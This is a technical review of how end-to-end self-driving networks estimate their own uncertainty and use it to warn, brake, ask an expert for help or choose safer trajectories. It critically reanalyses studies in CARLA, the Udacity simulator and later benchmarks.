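Michelmore and colleagues give their safety estimates with a margin of 0.05, but they don't state the number of runs or $\delta$. Even if the margin holds, an estimate of 1.00 is compatible with one unsafe drive in 20.

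The guarantee covers only the sampling error in a finite number of independent trials. The trials must sample whatever varies, such as weather and traffic, since 738 repetitions of an identical drive count as one observation. The guarantee doesn't cover differences between CARLA and a real road, scenarios outside the test, or errors in the approximate posterior. If mean-field variational inference makes the spread of weights too narrow, more samples bring the estimate closer to the confidence under that narrow distribution, not under the true posterior.

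The bound also applies to only one estimate at a time. With $\delta = 0.05$, about 30 of 600 steering decisions could have a confidence estimate outside the margin. Covering all 600 at once requires dividing $\delta$ by 600, which raises the number of samples per decision from 738 to 2,018.

Later work in CARLA has looked for other ways to obtain a guarantee. *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* (2025) estimates the safety of an emergency-braking controller from its detector's error rates. In 500 drives at 6 m/s towards a parked car, the researchers collected 181,000 readings of whether the detector recognized the car at each distance. They then calculated a range for the controller's safety, which always contained the confidence interval from actual braking runs. When the calculation ignored the uncertainty in the detection rates, the range never contained the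 true value.

*Testing Between the Test Cases* (2026) replaces sampling with formal verification, which checks a steering network mathematically for a continuous range of images between two rendered frames. This removes the sampling error for that range. Larger networks take more computation to verify, so the researchers verified a small one that only steers, with the car moving at a constant 20 mph.

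### Stopping for a parked car

In the collision experiment, the car started 40 metres from the obstacle. Michelmore and colleagues first let the network drive without any safety rule and watched its uncertainty as the car approached. Mutual information, the part of the uncertainty that comes from disagreement between sampled networks, rose sharply near the obstacle. They used these runs to choose thresholds for three warnings:

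| Network output | Response |
|---|---|
| Confidence below 0.6 | Brake safely and ask the operator to take over |
| Confidence from 0.6 to below 0.7 | Slow down and alert the operator |
| Confidence of at least 0.7, but mutual information above 0.45 | Slow down |
| Anything else | Drive on |

The mutual information rule can detect a minority of networks that firmly disagree with the rest. If 75% of the networks are certain of one steering angle and 25% are certain of a very different one, the confidence is 0.75, which is too high to trigger a warning. But the mutual information is 0.56 (in natural logarithms), so the car slows down. With a 90–10 split, the mutual information is only 0.33, and the car does not slow down.

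Michelmore and colleagues set the thresholds on closed-loop drives because the network's steering determines which images it receives, but this also means they fitted the thresholds to the car's approach to one obstacle. They didn't test whether the same thresholds would stop the car before it reached a different hazard.

The effect of the warnings is reported only for variational inference. In unfamiliar conditions, safety rose from 0.00 to 0.90, with a margin of 0.05 on each figure, so the warnings prevented roughly nine collisions in ten. In the training conditions, safety was 1.00 and the car never stopped to ask for help. The test in training conditions matters because a car that braked at the start of every drive would also avoid every collision.

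However, the experiment did not test the unfamiliar conditions without an obstacle. If those conditions alone lowered the confidence below 0.6, the car would have stopped on an empty road too. It would still have avoided the parked vehicle, but the unfamiliar image would have triggered the warning, not the obstacle. Michelmore and colleagues had also trained on an empty straight road, so they could have run this test. Without it, the 0.90 shows that the warnings came in time, but not that they were specific to a coming collision.

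### The roundabout in other weather

For the roundabout, Michelmore and colleagues placed the car about 10 metres from the entrance and drew boundaries around the safe part of the road. The autopilot had demonstrated how to take the first exit. Each network then had to make the same turn in several kinds of weather:

| Inference method | Safety across all weather | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 0.766 | Widely varying paths, some of which crossed the boundaries |
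| Variational inference | 0.91 | Drifting into the centre lane |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.58 (0.87 without rain) | Rain |

Monte Carlo dropout was the only method with a perfect score in the training weather, but it had the lowest score once rain was included. Good driving in familiar conditions therefore did not predict how the network would drive in rain. Poor image features are unlikely to fully explain this failure, because the variational network reused the dropout network's early image-processing layers and drove consistently across weather conditions.

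The overall safety figures are hard to interpret without knowing how often each weather condition occurred, because they depend on that mix. For rain to lower the dropout network's safety from 0.87 to 0.58, at least a third of the runs must have been rainy, even if every rainy run failed. If only a tenth of the runs had been rainy, the same network would have scored at least 0.78.

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, the most faithful approximation of the posterior, did not produce the safest driving. Michelmore and colleagues attribute this to its wide variance, which sent more of its paths over the boundaries, though they consider that variance useful for avoiding collisions. A method that steers worse can therefore still give better warnings. The roundabout test measures only steering. It includes no stopping rule, and they don't report whether the dropout network's uncertainty rose in the rain before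 the car left the road.

They also present the framework as a test of robustness to new locations and to noise in the camera image, but give no separate safety figures for either. They suggest using low safety scores to decide where to collect more data. They expect that training in all weather would restore the dropout network's perfect score, but they didn't retrain it to find out.

### Crash warnings in the Udacity simulator

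Two studies measured false alarms more directly, but in Udacity's self-driving simulator rather than CARLA. Their networks mainly had to keep the car on a track, without CARLA's urban traffic. In both studies, the researchers compared uncertainty before failures with uncertainty during normal driving, and warnings did not trigger braking.

In the earlier study, *Evaluating Uncertainty Quantification in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Control*, Michelmore, Kwiatkowska and Gal (2018) trained two PilotNet variants with dropout, one that output a steering angle directly and one that chose among 200 intervals. They ran each image through the network 128 times, and labelled 200 images by hand according to whether the predicted angle would keep the car on the road for about three seconds. The variance of the direct network separated safe from unsafe angles only slightly better than guessing, with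 an area under the ROC curve of 0.64. Mutual information from the other network reached 0.77, the best of the measures they tried. The second network also drove better, so the difference between these scores doesn't reflect the choice of measure alone.

Mutual information was most informative about actual crashes three seconds before they happened. At the paper's chosen threshold, the true alarm rate was 73% and the false alarm rate was 28%. The simulator sent about six images per second, so roughly 100 images in a minute of harmless driving would exceed the threshold, too many for the car to brake at each one.

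In the five crashes that Michelmore and colleagues described individually in 2018, uncertainty first crossed a threshold between 3.5 and 7.5 seconds before impact. These early warnings are hard to interpret because more than a quarter of harmless images were also above the threshold, so uncertainty would likely cross it within any seven seconds even without a crash. The clearest peaks came later, between 1.2 and 5.2 seconds before impact.

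*Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (Grewal, Tonella and Stocco, 2024) compares dropout with deep ensembles on 265 failures in which the car left the track. Some came from rain, fog, snow or darkness, which were absent from the sunny training data. Others occurred in sunshine because the researchers had built faults into the network.

They set the alarm threshold without using any failures. They recorded the highest uncertainty in each short window of normal driving, fitted a gamma distribution to these values, and placed the threshold at a high percentile, such as the 99th. This avoids tuning the alarm to a known hazard, as the CARLA experiment had done. The results below are averages over the three groups of failures. Precision is the share of alarms that were correct, and recall is the true alarm rate:

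| Method | Precision | Recall | Recall 1 second ahead | Recall 3 seconds ahead | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout, 32 samples | 37% | 92% | 98% | 83% | 13.6 ms |
| Ensemble of 5 | 78% | 94% | 100% | 84% | 2.5 ms |
| Ensemble of 50 | 96% | 94% | 100% | 84% | 17.7 ms |

Both methods detected most failures and differed mainly in their false alarms. Nearly two thirds of the dropout alarms were false, compared with about one in five for the small ensemble. That ensemble was also faster because it ran five networks per image instead of 32 dropout samples. It performed worst in extreme weather and light, where its precision fell to 42%.

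These percentages are probably somewhat optimistic because Grewal and colleagues chose the best settings and percentile for each method from results on the same failures. They also caution that their findings may not apply to other driving programs or simulators. Michelmore and colleagues' CARLA study did not include ensembles, so it can't show whether the ensemble's advantage holds for a parked car. Filos and colleagues did measure ensemble disagreement before crashes in CARLA, but with planners that output whole trajectories.

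### Evidence since 2025

No team appears to have repeated the parked-car experiment in CARLA in 2025 or 2026. Newer studies elsewhere test whether dropout uncertainty is related to failures in more capable driving programs.

*Uncertainty-Driven Self-Play for Robust Multi-Agent Driving Policies* (Marvi, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) trained cars by reinforcement learning in PufferDrive, a fast simulator, using traffic scenes from Waymo's recordings. The cars received the positions of roads and other vehicles directly, without a camera. Of the tenth of cars with the lowest dropout uncertainty, 1.01% failed, compared with 14.96% of the tenth with the highest. Failures included collisions, leaving the road and not finishing. Uncertainty therefore helps predict failure, but an alarm for the most uncertain tenth would be wrong about 85% of the time.

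Dropout did worse in *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Xiong, Liu and colleagues, 2025). They studied UniAD, a large network that detects other road users, predicts their movements and plans a path. On real recordings from the nuScenes dataset, they tried to identify plans that would bring the car within a metre of another road user. About 8% of the plans did. The spread of the planned endpoints under dropout had an area under the ROC curve of 0.64. At a threshold that caught half of the dangerous plans, only 13% of its alarms were correct.

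An ensemble of five models reached 0.82. Each member checked whether its plan overlapped with the predicted position of another road user, and the members voted, so the score did not measure disagreement alone. The same method reached only 0.70 on VAD, a second planner. Xiong and colleagues got the best result, 0.90 on UniAD, by training a small additional network on examples of dangerous and safe plans. The network used the planner's internal features and predicted paths.

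This gap is plausible because uncertainty about a path is different from danger on it. A planner can be unsure which of two empty lanes to take, or confidently plan a path through a car it has failed to detect. Xiong and colleagues' additional network learns to predict danger directly, but it needs labelled examples of dangerous plans. Braking when the network raised an alarm reduced UniAD's collision rate in dangerous scenarios from 63.9% to 23.7% in NeuroNCAP, a closed-loop simulator that generates camera images from real scenes.

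## Can a planner choose safer trajectories by weighing its own uncertainty?

A planner that compares several trajectories can use the disagreement between its networks to choose a different path, not just to brake. Filos and colleagues built such a planner in 2020, called robust imitative planning (RIP). After training only in Town01, RIP completed 42% of its drives through roundabouts without an infraction, while a comparable single-network planner completed 20%. Its advantage may be limited to unfamiliar road shapes, since in a later test in ordinary traffic it failed more often than the single-network planner.

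### Scoring a plan with one network

RIP extends an earlier planner, the deep imitative model. In *Deep Imitative Models for Flexible Inference, Planning, and Control*, Rhinehart, McAllister and Levine (2018) trained a network to predict where an expert driver would go over the next four seconds. The network receives a lidar scan, the car's recent positions and the state of the traffic light. It outputs a probability density over whole trajectories, so it can also score any trajectory a planner proposes. A high density means an expert would plausibly drive that way.

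For a trajectory $y$ with positions $s_1, \dots, s_T$, the log-density is a sum over small steps:

$$\log q(y \mid x, \theta) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \mathcal{N}(s_t;\, \mu_t, \Sigma_t)$$

The network computes each mean $\mu_t$ and covariance $\Sigma_t$ from the scene $x$ and the earlier positions. Each Gaussian has only one peak, but a small difference in the first steps shifts all the later Gaussians, so the density over whole trajectories can favour both a left and a right turn over driving straight.

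At a junction, an expert might turn either way, so the planner also needs a destination. A route planner supplies a goal $\mathcal{G}$, such as a waypoint further along the road, and the car follows the trajectory that maximizes

$$\underbrace{\log q(y \mid x, \theta)}_{\text{how expert-like}} + \underbrace{\log p(\mathcal{G} \mid y)}_{\text{how close to the goal}}.$$

If the goal term is a Gaussian with a tolerance of $\epsilon$, ending a distance $d$ from the waypoint lowers a plan's score by $d^2 / 2\epsilon^2$. With a tolerance of 1 m, ending 2 m away lowers it by 2. The planner follows the gradient of this sum to improve a trajectory step by step, and a simple controller turns the result into steering, throttle and brake commands.

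The expert-like term can compensate for a bad goal. When Rhinehart and colleagues placed waypoints on the wrong side of the road, the car still headed towards them but stayed on the correct side, because plans in the wrong lane had a very low density.

That correction depends on the density being accurate. In an unfamiliar scene, the network extrapolates and may assign far too high a density to a dangerous trajectory. The planner searches for the highest score, so it is likely to find such a trajectory.

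### Combining the scores of several networks

RIP uses an ensemble of networks, each trained on its own random resample of the Town01 recordings. A resample contains, on average, about 63% of the distinct examples. Every network scores each candidate plan, a rule combines the scores, and the planner looks for the plan with the highest combined score.

Suppose three networks score four plans, all of which end equally close to the goal. The scores are log-densities, so a difference of one point is a factor of about 2.7:

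| Plan | Network 1 | Network 2 | Network 3 | Average | Worst | Best | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1 | −10 | −8 | −6.3 | −10 | −1 | 14.9 |
| B | −9 | −1 | −8 | −6.0 | −9 | −1 | 12.7 |
| C | −3 | −3 | −4 | −3.3 | −4 | −3 | 0.2 |
| D | −2 | −2 | −5 | −3.0 | −5 | −2 | 2.0 |

A planner with only network 1 picks A, although network 2 gives that plan a density about 8,100 times lower. The worst-case rule picks C, whose lowest score is higher than that of any other plan. This rule comes from robust control, where controllers are designed for the least favourable model that the evidence still allows. The average rule picks D because its better scores from the other two networks outweigh a somewhat worse score from network 3.

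The best-case rule compares the highest scores, so A and B tie. Filos and colleagues included this rule as a baseline. It uses as many networks as the other rules but keeps only the most optimistic score.

They present the average rule as Bayesian model averaging. However, it averages log-densities, while the usual Bayesian prediction averages the densities themselves, and the two can rank trajectories differently. In the example, the average density is about 0.123 for A and B, 0.092 for D and 0.039 for C. B's is slightly the highest, even though two of the three networks assign it a density close to zero. Averaging the logarithms prevents this because a density close to zero has a very large negative logarithm. The average rule is therefore quite cautious too, which may be why its results in CARLA are often close to those of the worst-case rule.

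Adding the goal can change the choice. If the tolerance is 1 m, and C ends 2 m from the waypoint while D ends on it, C's worst score falls to −6 and the worst-case rule switches to D. The worst-case rule can also be too cautious, because one badly trained network can make it reject every good plan. For such cases, Filos and colleagues suggest using a low quantile of the scores instead of the minimum.

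### Disagreement as a sign of novelty

RIP measures epistemic uncertainty as the variance of a plan's log-density across the networks:

$$u(y) = \operatorname{Var}_{\theta}\big[\log q(y \mid x, \theta)\big]$$

In the example, the variance across the networks' scores is 14.9 for A and 0.22 for C, so it is 67 times as high for A. The goal term doesn't affect the variance because it adds the same amount to all three scores.

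RIP calculates the variance for the plan it has chosen, so the signal describes the plan more than the scene. With an alarm threshold of 5, a planner that chose A would raise the alarm, while one that chose C in the same scene would not. This makes sense if C is safe. But the networks may also agree on C because they share an error, and then the planner would give no warning.

The size of the variance depends on how narrow the networks' predictions are. Suppose two networks predict positions 1 m apart and the plan follows one of them exactly. If both networks predict a standard deviation of 1 m, their log-densities for that position differ by 0.5. If both predict 0.5 m, the difference is 2 and the variance is 16 times as high, although the predicted positions are still 1 m apart. As with dropout, a threshold tuned for one ensemble may therefore not suit another.

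### Turns, hills and roundabouts

To test the rules, Filos and colleagues created CARNOVEL, a CARLA benchmark with 27 tasks in four groups. Seven tasks have turns that are not right angles, four have hills, five have roundabouts and eleven take place in busy towns. Each task had ten trials with a random starting state. The success rates below are percentages:

| Task group | Drives | Worst-case rule | Average rule | Best-case rule | Single network |
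|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal turns | 70 | 87 ± 14 | 84 ± 14 | 69 ± 9 | 74 ± 11 |
| Hills | 40 | 88 ± 13 | 98 ± 8 | 75 ± 0 | 70 ± 11 |
| Roundabouts | 50 | 42 ± 6 | 38 ± 6 | 6 ± 10 | 20 ± 9 |
| Busy towns | 110 | 63 ± 5 | 65 ± 23 | 51 ± 21 | 47 ± 15 |

Both cautious rules beat the single network in every group. RIP's advantage depends on how the planner combines the networks' scores, not just on having more networks. The best-case rule also used an ensemble but succeeded in only three of 50 roundabout drives, against 21 for the worst-case rule. Neither cautious rule was consistently better than the other. The average rule did ten points better on hills, and the worst-case rule did four points better in roundabouts.

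The error bars are wide. If they are standard errors, as Filos and colleagues label them, the 13-point advantage on abnormal turns could easily be noise. But the figures match the standard deviation between the ten rounds of trials. For example, 42 ± 6.32 is exactly what results if the worst-case planner succeeds in two of the five roundabouts in nine rounds and in three in the tenth. The true standard errors would then be about a third as large, 2 points for this planner and 3 for the single network, and the 22-point gap between them would be well beyond chance.

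That calculation covers only the variation between repeated drives on the same routes. The single network usually completed one of the five roundabouts and the worst-case rule two, a gap of about one roundabout. A different set of five could have given a larger gap or none.

Infractions per kilometre did not always fall. On abnormal turns, the average rule raised the success rate from the single network's 74% to 84%, but it also raised the infraction rate from 5.6 to 7.9. Combined with the average distances, these rates imply that the average rule committed more infractions per failed drive, with about 56 in 11 failed drives against 42 in 18 for the single network. The worst-case rule had a lower infraction rate than the single network in all four groups, although on abnormal turns the difference was small (4.9 against 5.6) and the spread was several times larger.

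Filos and colleagues give the busy-town results only in an appendix. The program that read the true state of the world from the simulator did best, succeeding in 65.5% of drives, against 64.5% for RIP's average rule and 62.7% for its worst-case rule. Accurate information about other cars may therefore help as much as caution in busy traffic. It did not help on new road shapes, since the same program had failed every roundabout drive.

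How a planner searches for plans also limits what it can do. As an alternative to following the gradient, Filos and colleagues tried choosing from 64 fixed trajectories derived from the expert's driving in Town01. This made planning 20 times faster without doing harm in familiar scenes, but they found the fixed set "not useful" in unfamiliar ones. A likely reason is that the set may have lacked a suitable trajectory, in which case no combination rule could select one.

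An open-loop test on real recordings gave smaller gains. On nuScenes data from Boston, the average distance between the planned and recorded positions was 3.29 m for the worst-case rule, 3.39 m for the average rule and 3.64 m for the single network. Filos and colleagues could not choose how the benchmark split its scenes into training and test data, so they do not claim this test contains a distribution shift.

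### Warnings four seconds before a crash

A robust planner still needs a warning for scenes in which none of its plans is good. Filos and colleagues tested the variance as a warning on their 50 crash scenes for each method. They chose to measure the uncertainty four seconds before impact with studies of drivers' reaction times in mind. CARNOVEL's detection score is the correlation between this uncertainty and infractions.

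RIP's variance was a useful indicator of a coming crash. The single network had no such variance, so Filos and colleagues used its negative log-density, which is high when the network assigns its own plan a low density. This measure could not detect the crashes, as one would expect when the planner searches for the plan with the highest density. In the worked example, network 1 picks A because A gets its best score, so that score does not show that the other networks rate A poorly.

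The comparison tested the two measures on different scenes, because each method contributed its own crashes. The methods also differ in both the number of networks and the statistic, so the comparison doesn't show how well another single-network measure would have done. Filos and colleagues conclude from a plot that the variance is useful, but their text gives no false alarm rate.

### Learning from the autopilot on the road

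Even the cautious rules failed most of the roundabout drives. Filos and colleagues therefore added a way to ask for help. In adaptive robust imitative planning, or AdaRIP, the car repeats the following steps while it drives:

1. It finds the best plan under the chosen rule and calculates the variance of that plan's log-density.
2. If the variance is below the threshold, it follows the plan.
3. If the variance is above the threshold, it asks an expert for a plan and follows that one instead.
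4. It stores the scene with the expert's plan and updates its networks on the stored examples.

In CARLA, the autopilot served as the expert. On the tasks where RIP had done worst, success rates rose with the number of demonstrations, as expected if the variance measures a lack of data. But the expert's plan also replaces the car's own plan in the difficult moment, so some of the improvement may come from that help rather than from what the networks learned. The published results do not separate the two effects.

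A car using AdaRIP asks for help only when its networks disagree. If all of them confidently choose the same wrong lane, AdaRIP stores no example to learn from. "Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?" therefore goes too far in claiming that AdaRIP can adapt to any distribution shift.

Filos and colleagues also admit two weaknesses that AdaRIP shares with many programs that learn while in use. Updating the networks on roundabouts can make them forget how to handle situations they could already handle (catastrophic forgetting), so a car might become worse at T junctions as it learns roundabouts. AdaRIP is also sample-inefficient. It may need many demonstrations before its driving improves, so each new kind of scene might require many requests for help. They leave both problems to future work. Other researchers have studied in more detail when a car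 should ask an expert for help.

### Later tests of RIP

The closest thing to an independent check is *Causal Imitative Model for Autonomous Driving* (Samsami, Salehkaleybar and colleagues, 2021), which used Filos and colleagues' published software framework to run RIP and the deep imitative model on 100 tasks in Town01 and 100 in Town02. All the training data came from Town01. The study counted two kinds of failure: hitting another car and inertia, in which the car stands almost still for at least 15 seconds before time runs out.

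| Planner | Town01: inertia | Town01: collision | Town01: total | Town02: inertia | Town02: collision | Town02: total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant speed | 0% | 71% | 71% | 0% | 71% | 71% |
| Single network | 40% | 25% | 65% | 30% | 44% | 74% |
| RIP | 42% | 35% | 77% | 43% | 40% | 83% |
| Causal model | 6% | 14% | 20% | 7% | 31% | 38% |

RIP failed more often than the single network in both towns. It even had a higher failure total than a car that followed the single network's path at constant speed, without slowing for traffic. In Town02, RIP had more inertia and slightly fewer collisions than the single network, which looks like excessive caution. In Town01, it had more of both, so caution can't be the whole explanation.

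The members of an ensemble can share an error because they all train on the same recordings of an expert. In those recordings, a stopped car usually stays stopped a moment later, so networks can learn to predict that a stopped car will not move. If every member gives "stay put" a high score, none of the combination rules will move the car, and the variance can remain low. The causal model addresses this problem by compressing the scene into 128 variables, keeping only the two that help to predict the expert's speed, and setting the car's speed from them. Both turned out to describe nearby cars.

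These results do not contradict the gains in roundabouts. Town02 has the same kind of streets as Town01, and Samsami and colleagues tested interaction with traffic rather than new road shapes. They used RIP as a baseline for their own method and did not specify which of RIP's rules they ran. The single network's 74% failure rate in Town02 is surprising, since Filos and colleagues had said the same planner solved nearly every route there in an earlier benchmark. Either the new tasks were much harder or the two versions of the planner differed.

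*Distribution-aware Goal Prediction and Conformant Model-based Planning for Safe Autonomous Driving* raises a different objection, that caution may not be the best remedy even for new road shapes. Francis, Chen and colleagues (2022) tested a planner called DGP on CARNOVEL. DGP detects obstacles in the camera image, predicts several possible goal positions, and calculates a trajectory to a goal with a model of how the car moves. It does not estimate model uncertainty. DGP succeeded in 80% of the roundabout drives, 100% on hills and 76% in busy towns, ahead of RIP's worst-case rule in all three. On abnormal turns it reached 83%, slightly below RIP's 87%.

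DGP's success in roundabouts may come from predicting its goals relative to a smooth line through the route's waypoints. "20 m further along the lane" then means much the same in a roundabout as on a street in Town01, which removes part of the distribution shift before the network makes its prediction. RIP does not remove the shift, but tries to choose a safe trajectory despite it.

But the 38-point gap is less certain than it looks. Francis and colleagues reused the published figures for RIP instead of running it again, and DGP used a camera where RIP used lidar. DGP's cars also covered 126 m on average in the roundabout tasks, against 217 m for RIP's worst-case rule. RIP's cars may have driven past their destinations, or the routes may have differed.

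Francis and colleagues also criticize RIP for not considering moving obstacles. RIP's lidar scan includes other cars, but its objective has no separate term for hitting one. A collision course lowers the score only if the networks have learned that experts avoid it. The busy-town results only partly support this criticism. DGP completed more drives than RIP with the worst-case rule but had more infractions per kilometre (5.5 against 3.2).

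### Keeping several interpretations of a scene

RIP compares several networks' evaluations of one plan. *DriveMind* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a single network to compare several interpretations of the scene. A car slowing down ahead may be giving way, preparing to turn or reacting to something out of sight. A program that settles on one explanation may act on the wrong one before the next images can correct it.

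DriveMind keeps four short written interpretations, each linked to one of four manoeuvres: stop, decelerate, go straight or change lane. At first, each has a weight of 0.25. About twice a second, a vision-language model, which takes in images and text and writes text, rewrites every interpretation to fit the latest image. It then rates each one from 1 to 10. After rescaling the rating to a score $s_k$ between 0 and 1, the program updates the weight $w_k$:

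$$w_k \;\leftarrow\; \frac{w_k\, e^{s_k/\beta}}{\sum_j w_j\, e^{s_j/\beta}}$$

A small $\beta$ makes the weights react strongly to differences in score. If the weights become too concentrated, DriveMind draws four new interpretations in proportion to the weights, rewrites any near-duplicates and resets all the weights to 0.25.

Another network turns the result into a path about ten times per second. It receives the camera features and a weighted average of the four interpretations, each encoded as a list of numbers. All the interpretations can therefore affect the path, but the average of "stop" and "go straight" may not correspond to a sensible action, so the network has to learn from examples how to handle such mixtures.

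The program tracks its uncertainty as the entropy of the weights. Four equal weights give the maximum of 1.39. In one example, the car is about to turn left while a cyclist approaches the crossing. The weights move to 0.78 for decelerating and 0.22 for stopping. If each manoeuvre has one interpretation left, the entropy is then 0.53.

This entropy measures uncertainty about the scene, not model uncertainty. DriveMind uses one network with fixed weights to generate and rate all the interpretations, so it doesn't test whether another network that fits the training data equally well would rate them differently. In a roundabout unlike anything in the training data, the network could give a wrong interpretation 9 points and the others 2, and the entropy would be low despite the lack of relevant data.

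The entropy needs careful interpretation even as a measure of uncertainty about the scene, because the update multiplies the weights at every step as if each image were new evidence. Suppose two interpretations start with equal weights and have scores of 0.9 and 0.3, with a $\beta$ of 0.5. After one update, the weights are 0.77 and 0.23. After three updates with the same scores, they are 0.97 and 0.03, and the entropy has dropped from 0.69 to 0.12, although the later images may have shown nothing new. The requested rating also covers how well an interpretation fits what the car should do now, so the weights mix beliefs about the scene with preferences about actions. Shi and colleagues describe the weights as relative support, not calibrated probabilities.

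DriveMind also does not act on the entropy it records. The weights influence the path, but no entropy threshold makes the car brake or hand over control. The driving results therefore test whether using several interpretations helps, not whether entropy works as a warning.

On Bench2Drive, Shi and colleagues compared DriveMind with a version that used the same two networks but formed a single interpretation from the current image:

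| Measure | Single interpretation | DriveMind |
|---|---|---|
| Driving score | 68.5 | 81.4 |
| Success rate | 41.4% | 54.1% |
| Success rate, giving way | 30% | 70% |
| Success rate, overtaking | 58% | 91% |
| Driving score, junctions without traffic lights | 54.4 | 74.4 |
| Driving score, junctions with traffic lights | 58.8 | 64.6 |
| Success rate, junctions with traffic lights | 12% | 4% |

The overall gain is unlikely to come from stopping early, since a successful drive has to reach the end of the route without an infraction. The benchmark's efficiency score, which reflects driving speed, fell from 135 to 115, so DriveMind probably drove more cautiously. The largest gains came where the car has to guess what other road users intend, but fewer drives than before succeeded at traffic lights, where the car mostly has to follow a rule.

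It is less clear how much of this improvement comes from weighing alternatives. A version with only two interpretations, "go straight" and "stop", reached a driving score of 70.0, 1.5 points above the version with one. Most of the gain appeared only with four interpretations, which added decelerating and changing lane. The extra manoeuvres may have helped more than the extra interpretations. The full version also carries its interpretations from one image to the next, while the comparison version starts afresh each time, so memory could explain part of the difference.

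The weights contain useful information. With the same interpretations, weights from the ratings predicted the expert's manoeuvre in 93.0% of frames, compared with 77.9% for equal weights and 64.4% for random ones. Shi and colleagues did not report closed-loop drives with equal weights, which would have shown how much the ratings improve the driving itself. On NAVSIM, where the recorded surroundings do not react to the car, using several interpretations raised the score only slightly, from 78.2 to 81.0. They attribute the small gain to this lack of interaction, because an early misreading of the scene does not affect what the car sees later.

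DriveMind also fails when something appears suddenly. Its interpretations are up to half a second old, so none of the four includes a pedestrian who has stepped out from behind a van in that time. A car at 40 km/h travels 5.6 m in half a second. DriveMind's overall score on Bench2Drive is also lower than that of SimLingo, which reached 85.1 in the CLEAR comparison without keeping several interpretations. When Shi and colleagues tried adding their method to SimLingo and other driving models, the results were unstable.

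## What happens when high uncertainty makes the car brake or change its action?

DriveMind records its uncertainty but never brakes because of it. EnDfuser, another planner for CARLA, samples 128 trajectories for every scene and can brake when their speeds diverge. *Using Diffusion Ensembles to Estimate Uncertainty for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Wintel, Høeg and colleagues, 2025), the first version of the study, reported that this rule added half a point on Longest6. Wintel and colleagues later used nine times as many test runs and found that, with the rule, the average driving score rose from 76.4 to 78.1 on LAV but fell from 62.6 to 61.9 on Longest6. Both changes are small compared with the variation between runs.

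### From 128 trajectories to a braking rule

EnDfuser keeps the camera and lidar processing of TransFuser++ and replaces its planner with a diffusion model. In training, the model receives recorded trajectories mixed with random noise:

$$\tau^k = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_k}\,\tau^0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_k}\,\epsilon$$

Here $\tau^0$ is the recorded trajectory, $\epsilon$ is Gaussian noise, and $\bar\alpha_k$ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as the noise level $k$ rises. The model learns to predict the noise from the noisy trajectory and the scene. During driving, the model starts from pure noise and removes the noise in a few steps. Different starting noise can produce a different trajectory, and computing 128 trajectories in parallel takes hardly longer than computing one.

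Each trajectory has eight positions, a quarter of a second apart. EnDfuser calculates a desired speed from the first second of each trajectory and uses the variance of the 128 speeds as its uncertainty estimate. The car normally follows one trajectory, drawn at random, but with the safety rule it brakes whenever the variance exceeds a threshold, such as 0.4.

How much disagreement that takes depends on the speed. If a share $q$ of the trajectories stop and the rest continue at speed $v$, the variance is

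$$q(1-q)\,v^2.$$

With speeds in metres per second, one stopping trajectory out of 128 gives a speed variance of 0.50 at 8 m/s (29 km/h), which is enough to make the car brake. At 2 m/s, at least 15 of the 128 have to stop before the car brakes. Wintel and colleagues warn that speed variance may not suit a wider range of speeds, and they don't expect their fixed threshold to work in other settings.

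Wintel and colleagues call their method "ensemble diffusion", but all 128 trajectories come from one network with fixed weights, so the variance among them mostly reflects aleatoric uncertainty. They acknowledge that the variance can't separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty.

### A gain on one benchmark

They tested each setting in 27 evaluations per benchmark, with three trained networks and nine repetitions of each:

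| Benchmark | Threshold | Driving score | Route completed | Vehicle collisions per km | Timeouts per km |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAV | No rule | 76.4 ± 5 | 98.7% | 0.37 | 0.04 |
| LAV | 0.4 | 78.1 ± 4 | 98.9% | 0.32 | 0.07 |
| LAV | 0.3 | 77.1 ± 5 | 98.7% | 0.34 | 0.08 |
| Longest6 | No rule | 62.6 ± 6 | 91.8% | 1.10 | 0.16 |
| Longest6 | 0.4 | 61.9 ± 6 | 90.1% | 1.02 | 0.20 |
| Longest6 | 0.3 | 61.6 ± 6 | 91.6% | 1.11 | 0.17 |

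Wintel and colleagues describe the LAV result as a 1.7% increase, but it is 1.7 points, or 2.2%. Even if all 27 evaluations were independent, the 95% interval for this difference would run from about −0.7 to 4.1 points, so the results are compatible with no effect. Their appendix gives another reason to doubt an effect, because removing the noise in four steps instead of two, without any braking rule, also gave a score of 78.1.

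A braking rule can also raise the driving score just by making the car slower. The EnDfuser paper tested this on LAV, where the model averages only 8.2 km/h, by reducing its speed everywhere by 0.5 or 1.0 km/h. The larger reduction raised the driving score about as much as the safety rule did, but caused more timeouts. The paper concludes that the rule tends to brake in potentially dangerous situations. The rule's fewer timeouts support this, but its gain in driving score is not evidence of well-timed braking, because slowing the car everywhere produced a similar gain.

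EnDfuser's uncertainty often rises just before it pulls away from a standstill. Braking at that moment keeps the car stopped, which may explain the rule's own timeouts.

### Seven frames in nine hours

It is also unclear how often the rule made the car brake at all. Wintel and colleagues recorded the variance during a full Longest6 evaluation of about 700,000 frames and found values above 0.4 in fewer than 0.001% of them, or fewer than seven frames. An evaluation covers about 50 km at an average of 5.3 km/h, so it lasts more than nine hours, while seven frames last about a third of a second.

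Braking for a third of a second in nine hours could hardly change the average speed or the collision rate. Yet Wintel and colleagues report that the car brakes more often and drives more slowly as the threshold falls, and they attribute the gain on LAV to a threshold of 0.4. The rule may have triggered more often on LAV, where the car drives faster. The published percentage could also be a fraction of 0.001 mislabeled as a percentage, which would mean the car braked for 700 frames, or about 35 seconds. If the published figure is correct, the small changes on Longest6 are almost certainly noise.

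The variance does contain information about traffic. High values cluster at intersections, at bends, and where the benchmark stages hazards. Wintel and colleagues reviewed the 100 most uncertain moments of one Longest6 evaluation and found that 83 occurred during interactions with other road users, including 36 in which the car was changing lanes or crossing a junction. They attribute the other 17, which had no visible cause, to causal confusion, in which a network has learned to react to something that accompanied the expert's behaviour but did not cause it.

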